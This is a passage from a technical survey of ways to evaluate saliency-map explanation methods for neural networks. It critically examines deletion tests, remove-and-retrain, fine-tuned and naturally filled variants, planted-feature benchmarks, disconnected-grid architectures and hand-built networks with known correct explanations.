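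For a softmax classifier, logits aren't a reliable guide to whether the model treats two inputs alike. If every logit contains the shared term 10x₃ from the earlier example, raising x₃ by 1 raises them all by 10 without changing the probabilities. With δ = 5, the two inputs no longer count as similar. Inputs can also count as similar when their probabilities differ widely. If there are two classes and the predicted class's logit is 6 higher than the other, its probability is 99.8%. Lowering that logit by 5 stays within the limit but reduces the probability to 73%.

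A method that always returns the same map has a perfect OSR of zero on every model. The formula also favours methods with small scores, since it compares raw values. Dividing all of a method's scores by 100 divides its OSR by 100 without changing which pixels it ranks highest. Scaling every map to the same length before comparing them would solve this problem, but a method that always returns the same map would still have an OSR of zero.

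The size of the scores may help explain why the ranking stayed the same. If one method gives much larger scores than another on both models, its OSR will probably be worse on both, regardless of which method is more stable. Size can't be the whole explanation, because sensitivity also uses raw distances and its rankings did change. But sensitivity compared the image with other training images, while OSR compared it with generated near-copies, so size could affect them differently.

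Two models per dataset are not enough to show that the ranking is independent of the model, especially since each pair had the same architecture and differed mainly in the amount of training. Repetto and colleagues found that rankings reversed between different architectures of similar accuracy, although they used other scores. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily correct; for example, an alphabetical list of methods would never change with the model. The changes in Sensitivity's ranking may partly reflect real differences in how the methods behave on each model.

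Kiourti and colleagues want to distinguish wrong maps from accurate maps of badly trained models. To do that, a score has to compare the change in a method's map with the change in the correct map, r(f, x′) − r(f, x). OSR effectively assumes that inputs with similar logits have the same correct map, which is false for max(x₁, x₂).

Their results give another reason not to choose a method by robustness alone. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity, which they measured by removing groups of pixels and checking whether the logit fell in proportion to the pixels' scores. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between the two properties. SmoothGrad may have scored low on fidelity partly because it averages the effects of small changes around the image, while the fidelity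 test removes whole groups of pixels.

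## Scoring explanations by deleting parts of the input

A stable saliency map can still be wrong, so researchers also check maps against the model's behaviour, most often by deleting parts of the input. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change the output more than deleting others.

### The deletion test

A typical test on one image has these steps:

1. Compute the saliency map and rank the pixels by score.
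2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a filler, such as the average colour.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability or logit of the class.
4. Delete more pixels and repeat.
5. Plot the output against the share of pixels deleted, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is a good result because the output fell quickly. Some testers delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this order, deleting up to 90% of the pixels in 128 steps, and includes only images that the model classifies correctly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map should make the output rise quickly.

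The test favours some kinds of saliency map over others. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the gradient map is (3, 1), so the test deletes x₁ first. If deleted features are set to zero, the output falls from 8 to 5 to 0. Gradient times input gives (3, 5), so the test deletes x₂ first and the output falls faster, from 8 to 3 to 0. Both maps are exact, but the gradient gets the worse score because it doesn't measure the effect of removing a feature.

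Even a method that does measure the effect of removal may score poorly because the gaps disrupt the model's predictions and not because the method's ranking is wrong, as in the earlier example of the cow and the camel. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on images with such gaps reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the ordinary network couldn't use it.

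A model's reaction to the deletion itself can distort a comparison between two saliency methods, even on the same model, because the methods delete different pixels. One map may leave thousands of grey dots and another a single grey block, and one of these patterns may disrupt the model's output much more than the other.

### Remove and retrain

The obvious remedy is to adapt the model to images with deleted pixels. Hooker and colleagues do this with remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from each image, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be on the modified test images.

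Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 saliency methods and variants on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead. This required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did no better than random either. Only two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

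*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls remove-and-retrain one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But it does so by replacing the model, which can make its scores misleading. Suppose that two features are exact copies of each other, and that a model uses only the first to separate two equally common classes, with 95% accuracy. Deleting the first feature lowers the accuracy to chance (50%), so the deletion test correctly shows that the model depends on it. A new model trained without the first feature learns to use the second and is again 95% accurate. Remove-and-retrain therefore rates the first feature as unimportant, and a map that correctly marks only this feature gets no credit.

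Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features are a problem, and recommend deleting different amounts to look for a sudden fall in accuracy. In the example, accuracy falls once both copies are deleted, which shows that the pair matters but not which copy the original model used. They also advise that, before retraining, testers mask any features the model is known to ignore. That would solve the problem here, but the tester would already need to know what the map is supposed to show.

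Hooker and colleagues' own experiment on artificial data has a similar problem. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the label, and all 16 contained different amounts of the same random noise. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started deleting the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a good score to the worst possible ranking.

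This ranking is the worst when judged against the task's ground truth, but it may not be the worst description of the model. A linear model can use uninformative features to cancel noise. If x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal, so a faithful map has to give x₂ a nonzero score even though x₂ carries no information on its own. Unfamiliar inputs also don't make a linear model behave unpredictably, because deleting a feature only removes that feature's contribution. The quick fall in accuracy therefore reflected the original model's behavior, which retraining hid.

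*GANMEX* (2020) draws much the same distinction, describing deletion as a measure of a particular model and remove-and-retrain as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible for an accurate network but not guaranteed.

### Other influences on the retrained network

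*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the poor results may come from the signs of the scores. For example, a tabby cat's stripes may be evidence for the class "tiger" and so have a negative score for "tabby cat". A test that deletes the highest-scoring parts first leaves the stripes in the picture, and the new network can use them to tell the cat from a dog or a car.

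Cai and colleagues therefore also ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. In one example, they used Integrated Gradients to choose which 90% of the pixels to delete. The retrained network was 6% less accurate than with random deletion, so the method beat the random ranking after all. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that just squaring the maps lifted the basic methods slightly above random. Ignoring the sign doesn't help with redundant features, which can have low scores of either sign.

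Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the gaps can also reveal the class. For example, suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test deletes it and leaves a gap on the same side. A retrained network can still use the gap to find the answer, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

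Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the test favours blurry maps. They blurred the maps from several methods without using the model or the image, and compared the scores before and after. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Since blurring can't add information about the model, they conclude that a better score doesn't show that a map contains more of that information.

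That conclusion is correct, but blurring could still make a map more accurate. If important pixels tend to lie together, averaging neighbouring scores may remove errors from a noisy map. Their comparison of two kinds of random deletion on bird photographs, neither of which uses the model, provides stronger evidence. When half of each image was deleted, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed a single rectangle. Any method that marks compact regions therefore has an advantage. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

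Song and colleagues also give an example of a map that scores better because it doesn't depend on the model. One of the two input features equals the label, and the other is random. The original map marks one or the other, depending on the model or the saliency method. The processed map always marks the feature that equals the label, whatever the model does. It scores better because deleting that feature always removes the answer.

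### Fine-tuning on partly deleted images

Later tests adapt the model less, and in a way that doesn't depend on the maps. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) divides an image into 16 patches, deletes one patch at a time and records how far the logit drops. The test result is the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total score in each patch, which equals 1 if both rank the patches in the same order.

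Before the test, the network is trained for 30 more rounds with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. The patch's position doesn't depend on the image, so it can't reveal the class. The same fine-tuned network is used to test every saliency method. Bhalla and colleagues also adapt the model to deletions in Distractor Erasure Tuning, but they choose what to delete based on each image.

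Hesse and colleagues compared 23 methods on ImageNet. The best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with random values as its baseline, scored only 0.25. Adding SmoothGrad to a method lowered its score. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, scored 0.797 with its own maps.

The drops come from occluding patches, so an occlusion map that used the same patches and filler would score 1 on any model. Integrated Gradients measures a different kind of importance and scores lower wherever the two differ, so a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that three quarters of the map is wrong. The scores also depended on the network and fell as ResNets became deeper, although the order of the methods stayed fairly similar across architectures.

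Hesse and colleagues checked that fine-tuning hadn't changed the ResNet-50 much. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. But fine-tuning did change how the model responded to deletions, which is what the test measures. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, the original was 41.9% accurate and the fine-tuned version 54.0%.

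Fine-tuning had a moderate effect on the ranking of methods. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that adaptation matters less when the gaps are small.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) limits the gaps in a different way. It fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input. The test then deletes a random selection of the map's top-ranked features, never more than the same share of the input. For example, if the limit is 10% and the test covers the top 40% of an image's pixels, it deletes at most a quarter of those pixels at a time.

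The test was checked by adding increasing amounts of random noise to existing maps. A good test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation between this order and the test's ranking when the test deletes top-ranked pixels. The signs are reversed from the original, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means its reverse.

| Images and maps | Deletion | Remove-and-retrain | Limited random deletion, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
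| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Remove-and-retrain ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues attribute this to leaked information and possibly to retraining that failed to converge. All four tests got the order right when they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

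In three of the four rows, random deletion was already perfect without fine-tuning. Much of the improvement therefore came from deleting less at a time, which doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning did help with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. It also helped with boiler sensor readings, raising the correlation from 0.53 to 0.86 when the test deleted low-ranked readings. However, a test could pass this experiment just by giving tidy maps better scores than noisy ones, even if the original map was wrong.

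Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and fine-tuning only the final layer. The earlier layers still respond to the same patterns, so the score reflects the original model more closely. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids having separate models for testing and use. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa to handle masked words from the start, so deletion tests don't give it unfamiliar inputs. Performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets. This is a good solution for a developer who can deploy the fine-tuned model, but an auditor has to test the model a company already uses.

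### More natural replacements

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to fill the gaps more naturally. Rong and colleagues do this in their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), which interpolates each deleted pixel from the surrounding ones and adds a little noise. This hides the shape of the gap. They report that retraining the model then made no significant difference to the results, and skipping it reduces computation by up to 99%.

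ROAD assumes that neighbouring values resemble each other. This is usually true of pixels, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the assumption restricts the test to images. ROAD also still favours compact regions, even though it hides the gaps left by deletion. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Generative models can fill the deleted region with more realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the region as part of the classifier's second most likely class. The method has to leave out classes that the generator draws badly, and it works with patches because the generator handles isolated pixels poorly. It also stops at 50% of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another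 object, which changes the prediction whether or not the deleted region mattered.

For some models, deleted regions cannot be filled in realistically. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies a classifier that distinguishes generated images from real ones. Filling a region with a diffusion model adds the traces that this classifier detects.

Cai and colleagues raise another objection to changing the filler: many saliency methods, such as Integrated Gradients, measure importance relative to a baseline, so a test with a different filler may penalize them just for using a different baseline.

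Natural filling also has the same weakness as occlusion with plausible replacements. If the first of the two copied features is deleted, natural filling restores it from the second, so the test scores the first as unimportant even without retraining the model.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much these choices matter for one medical classifier, a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The model was only 57% accurate on its 116 test scans. They argue that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful map should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one.

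They compared seven saliency methods and varied four parts of the test:

- the replacement for deleted patches
- whether the test deleted patches or restored them
- whether the score covered the whole curve or only the first 30%
- whether the maps explained one class or averaged over all three

The replacements were an extreme black, an extreme white, the lowest brightness in the scan, and attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) notes that removing information is a slightly better-defined problem for vision transformers, because they process an image as separate patches.

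The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the maps that explain one class. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
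| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM always took the first two places. They swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The lower places changed more. GMAR's place is also somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the study reports 0.445 for it with attention masking, which would put it behind HiResCAM.

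The choice of replacement had a much larger effect on how useful the maps seemed. With black patches, all the methods scored within about 0.01 of random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method clearly beat random order. A hospital that tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

The results for random deletion suggest why. The area was 0.355 with black patches but 0.512 with attention masking, so black patches reduced the model's confidence quickly wherever they were. Poolpol and colleagues therefore prefer attention masking, which they consider the most principled way to remove a patch. This is reasonable, but a transformer trained on complete scans may also give odd outputs when patches are missing, and a wider spread of scores doesn't prove that the order is right.

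Of the two best methods, Grad-CAM did better when the test restored patches, and Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions. These differences were small as well. Averaging the maps over the three classes had a much larger effect, worsening Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. Last-layer Attention, which can't distinguish between classes, scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps may come from its maps being specific to the class being explained. But the averaged versions also treated negative gradients differently, so the loss of class information may not account for the whole change.

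The procedure can also change what a response means. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) splits a model's response to altered images into these three parts. On one set of photographs, revealing the image in nested patches raised the total response by roughly 80%, but most of the increase was contradiction and fragility, not evidence. A larger response to a region therefore doesn't always mean the region supports the prediction more strongly.

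### The dilemma, and what each test can answer

A deletion score computed on the original model reflects both errors in the saliency map and the model's weakness on images with gaps. Adapting the model to such images reduces that weakness, but the score then describes a different model, which may use different evidence. Filling the gaps with realistic content avoids the need to adapt the model, but it depends on assumptions about the data and can hide which of several redundant features the model uses.

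Plain deletion still shows how a particular model responds to a particular filler. An engineer needs to know this if the gaps can occur in practice, for example because a broken sensor sends zeros. Remove-and-retrain shows whether a map highlights information that the rest of the input can't replace. That would help a hospital decide which measurements to stop collecting, since it would have to retrain its classifier without them anyway.

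Tests that fine-tune a model to handle inputs with missing parts can compare saliency methods on that model, so they suit a developer who plans to deploy it. Filling the deleted part of an image with natural-looking content shows whether the prediction would stay the same if that part looked different but still plausible.

For an auditor who can't change the model, the dilemma is less severe if the correct map r is defined in advance as the effect of replacing each patch with a stated filler. The map should then show the model's odd reaction to a grey patch, and any mismatch with r is an error in the method. But this standard is useful only if the auditor wants to know the effects of those replacements.

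## Testing on models whose correct explanation is known

Deletion tests infer what a model uses from how it responds to incomplete inputs. A tester who already knows what the model uses can instead compute a saliency map for one ordinary input and compare it with the correct map r. The model never receives an incomplete input, so it doesn't need fine-tuning. The tester also doesn't have to add noise to the input or decide how much the map should change.

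To know the correct map, a tester has to control how the model works. Expert annotations, such as the radiologists' marks that Baniecki and colleagues used, don't reveal the correct map. The tester can plant a feature in the training data and verify that the model relies on it, build a network in which some parts of the input can't affect the output, or set the parameters directly. Each approach gives more exact knowledge of the model than the one before, but the model is also less like the ones people use.

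### Planting a feature in the data

Suppose a tester adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer. A classifier trained on these images could use the watermark, or ignore it and look for the cancer. To rule out the second possibility, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, keep each label with probability q and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. With q = 0.5, the original image gives no information about the new label, so any accuracy well above 50% has to come from the watermark.

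Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. Each network's images had one of five planted changes: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a map's total absolute score that fell in the region where the change could appear. They counted this region even in images without the change, because a network's prediction can depend on the absence of a watermark.

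None of the five saliency methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put nearly all of the score in the region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the score there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put about 40% there. The maps also marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead someone who wants to know why a network gave a negative answer.

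But a correct map may score well below 100% on this test, because other pixels can affect the logit even when the watermark decides the class. Suppose the logit is 10w plus a small contribution from each of 1,000 background pixels, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it. Each background pixel is randomly 1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.01. The background usually changes the logit by only about 0.3, so the watermark practically always decides the class. Yet the 1,000 background scores of 0.01 add up to 10, so a correct map puts only half of its total score on the watermark.

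### Checking that the model uses the planted feature

Most benchmarks with planted features don't change the labels, so even a perfectly accurate model may ignore the feature. Faber and colleagues gave this warning about graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point and adds that a poorly trained network may use something else.

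In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of images, and a trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A saliency map that marked the central objects would have matched the dataset's design but been wrong about which objects the network used.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. A correct map was supposed to mark only the background, because the network was highly accurate on the background alone. But a network trained on these images could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Zhou and colleagues also criticise *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) for expecting a high score on an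 object that matched the label when the background was enough to predict the label.

Some recent benchmarks still use a model's accuracy to infer which features it relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The networks were about 99% accurate, and the paper reasonably concludes that they used the shapes instead of the backgrounds. But a network might recognise a square from one corner. A map that marked only that corner would then be faithful, and the benchmark would penalise it for missing the rest of the square.

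A better check is to reverse the correlation. If a watermark appeared on the cancer images during training, the tester moves it to the healthy images. Accuracy should stay high if the classifier ignores the watermark and collapse if it relies on the watermark. The planted patches in Bhalla and colleagues' X-rays passed this check.

Reversing the planted feature doesn't show that the model uses only that feature. With the watermark reversed, the classifier with 1,000 background pixels would be about 0% accurate, even though the background also affects its logit. The tester therefore also needs to keep the watermark in place, swap the rest of the picture and check whether the logit changes.

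Text models allow similar checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants words as shortcuts, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then tests whether saliency methods rank those words near the top. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gave five models rules meant to override their usual decisions. The smallest model followed them in 33.7% of cases, and the others in 88.4% to 96.5%. It scored the saliency maps only where a model had followed the rule. Without this filter, a faithful map of the smallest model would often have counted as wrong.

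### Constraining the architecture

A tester can also make it impossible for part of the input to affect a particular score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) arranges four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. In an ordinary network, all four can affect the score of every class. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, a saliency map for one breed may mark both dogs because both affect that breed's score.

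Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and then to its own final classifier. They call this setting DiFull because the photographs are fully disconnected. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so a correct map gives them zero. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that mark everything resembling the class.

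They used VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, and computed 2,000 maps per method. They scored each map by the share of its positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an even spread. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, since the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE was less reliable because it gives equal credit to all the pixels that a random mask leaves visible, including irrelevant ones.

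Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class because it uses the average gradient as the weight for every position in a grid. Suppose the grid has two positions, both with an activation of 1, and the output is the activation at the first. The gradient is (1, 0), its average is 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is (0.5, 0.5). The correct map is zero at the second position. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each position separately, didn't have this problem.

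This is clear evidence of an error in Grad-CAM, and no change in what the network uses could explain it. But passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method is correct. Guided backpropagation was almost perfect on the test, although it can give functionally equivalent models different maps. It passes because no signal can reach the disconnected photographs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to evaluate the scores within the photograph that does matter.

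Separating the photographs completely also makes the network unusual. Rao and colleagues therefore tried separating them only partially, which *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) presents as a more natural setting. Features near the border of a neighbouring photograph can then affect the score, so the tester no longer knows that everything outside the chosen photograph should get zero attribution.

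### Setting the parameters by hand

If a tester chooses all of a network's parameters, no training process can lead the network to use something unexpected. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models for this reason. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It finds the most common of several target colours in an image by detecting each colour and counting its pixels.

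The detector is made of ordinary ReLU units. For a whole number x, the function

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the value 5, the network computes ReLU(G(x, 4) − G(x, 5)), which is 1 − 0 = 1 at x = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 6. It does this for red, green and blue, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The output is 1 only if all three values match. Every pixel of a target colour therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter.

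Zhang and colleagues required a method to score at least 0.5 on F1. This measure combines the share of the map's score that falls on relevant pixels with the share of those pixels' importance that the map captures. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it. LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments.

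Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey with the value 20 in all three colours. The failure does not count strongly against the method, because the correct map here is defined relative to the grey background, while a black baseline produces a map relative to black. But users may not know what counts as background for a real network.

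Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check deletion tests such as Sensitivity-N, which removes groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in proportion to the pixels' scores. They built one version of the network that ignored unfamiliar colours and another that reacted to them unpredictably. For each version, they correlated a test's ranking of saliency methods with the ranking based on the known answer.

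| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The reaction to unfamiliar colours made all three tests less accurate, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues designed this reaction themselves, so the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show how unreliable the tests are on trained networks.

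Developers can also write a program and convert it into a model's parameters. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to a transformer's parts. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Tracr turns comparisons between positions in a text into attention matrices, and functions with a limited set of inputs into lookup tables. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that people can use the compiled models to check explanations from other tools.

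The known explanation also has to be correct for each input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using one list of important features for a whole dataset. Suppose a model outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and x₃ otherwise. All three features matter to the model overall, but at x₁ = 1 a small change in x₃ has no effect, so a saliency map for that input may correctly give x₃ a score of zero.

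### One function in many parameter settings

None of these tests directly measures whether a method is correct whatever the model's parameters are. A more direct test would have these steps:

1. Choose a function, some inputs, the correct map for each input, and the largest error to allow.
2. Build many networks that compute this function with different parameters.
3. Compute each network's maps and count the network as a failure if any error is too large.
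4. Repeat this for other functions and report the share of failures.

It is easy to make functionally equivalent networks. A tester can reorder the units in a layer, or multiply a ReLU unit's incoming parameters by a positive number and divide its outgoing ones by the same number. A tester can also add units whose contributions cancel. For example, ReLU(x) can be written as

(1 + a) · ReLU(x) − a · ReLU(x),

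for any positive a. The gradient at x = 1 is 1 for every a. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal to the second unit, so it gives x a score of 1 + a. If the largest allowed error is 0.1 and the tester draws a at random between 0 and 1, guided backpropagation is wrong for about 90% of the networks.

A method that always returned 1 would never fail on this function, so the test has to include functions with different correct maps. Methods that satisfy implementation invariance, such as the gradient, give the same map in every setting, so only testing them on new functions provides more information.

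*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) contains a small example of step 2, though it doesn't test saliency methods. Two programs detect the letter "a" followed by "b", one with a single joint rule and the other by combining separate checks for the two letters. Tracr compiled both into networks, whose outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. But a gradient also depends on how a network responds to values between the codes for "a" and "b", and the two networks may differ there. A tester would have to check whether they do before requiring identical gradient maps.

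Existing benchmarks that use many models usually vary more than the parameters. In *Pando* (2026), each language model learns a new decision rule based on up to 4 of 10 named fields. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages over four seeds, each with its own dataset and network. Its correct maps come from the formula that generated the labels, but the networks misclassified about 8% of the test examples on the simplest task, so they hadn't learned the formula exactly.

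One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows why testing on a single trained model isn't enough. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed "a", "an" and "the" in half of each review to match the label. They then measured how much of the network's attention went to these words, since people often read attention weights as a saliency map. In the first network, all the attention was on the informative words, but this pattern didn't persist when they trained the network ten more times. Over all 11 networks, the informative words received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was more than 97% accurate.

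Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* also varies the parameters, but on models whose correct explanation is unknown. It switches off random groups of parameters and checks whether the groups that most affect the prediction also most affect the map. This can reveal a map that ignores important parameters, but as in the parameter randomization test, a map that ranks features in the wrong order could still do well.

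Even a long run without failures leaves some doubt. If a method fails on a share p of networks, the chance that 50 randomly drawn networks show no failure is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

So after 50 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. The next table gives this upper limit for other numbers of networks.

| Networks tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
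| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One failure among the 50 raises the limit to 9.1%. The sample size is the number of networks, so testing 50 images on one network doesn't increase it. The calculation also requires the networks to be drawn independently, so 50 slightly modified copies of the same network don't qualify.

More importantly, the limit applies only to networks drawn in the same way. If the tester had drawn values of a between 0 and 0.1, guided backpropagation would have passed on every network, but the result would not have shown whether the method passes on networks with a larger a or on a network that someone had tuned to give misleading maps.

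Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models if its score reaches a chosen threshold on *every* model in the class. Testing can therefore disprove faithfulness with a single failure but cannot prove it. Deliberately searching for a parameter setting where the method fails is a more efficient way to disprove faithfulness than random sampling. For example, setting a = 1 shows that guided backpropagation can be wrong. Random sampling is useful for measuring how often a method fails on the networks that a particular training procedure produces.

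### From small constructed models to large trained ones

A failure on a ReLU network with hand-set weights refutes the claim that a method is correct for every ReLU network, but it doesn't show that the method also fails on large trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that tools which fail on its 86 small transformers won't be faithful on the best language models. Those tools look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about saliency methods.

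The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a constructed network can be difficult in ways that trained networks aren't. In Zhang and colleagues' colour detector, the output for the value 5 rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 4 to 5, then falls back to 0 at 6. Every pixel of a target colour therefore lies on a peak, where the slope jumps from 1 to −1. The derivative doesn't exist there, so the gradient that software returns depends on a programming convention. Inputs to trained networks rarely land exactly on such a point, so a gradient method could do badly on this detector and better on trained networks.

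Zhang and colleagues looked for the same failures in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients marked different objects when the baseline changed, and DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This suggests that the failures carry over, though the evidence consists of example images, and nobody knows which pixels VGG-16 used. They acknowledge that their own network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

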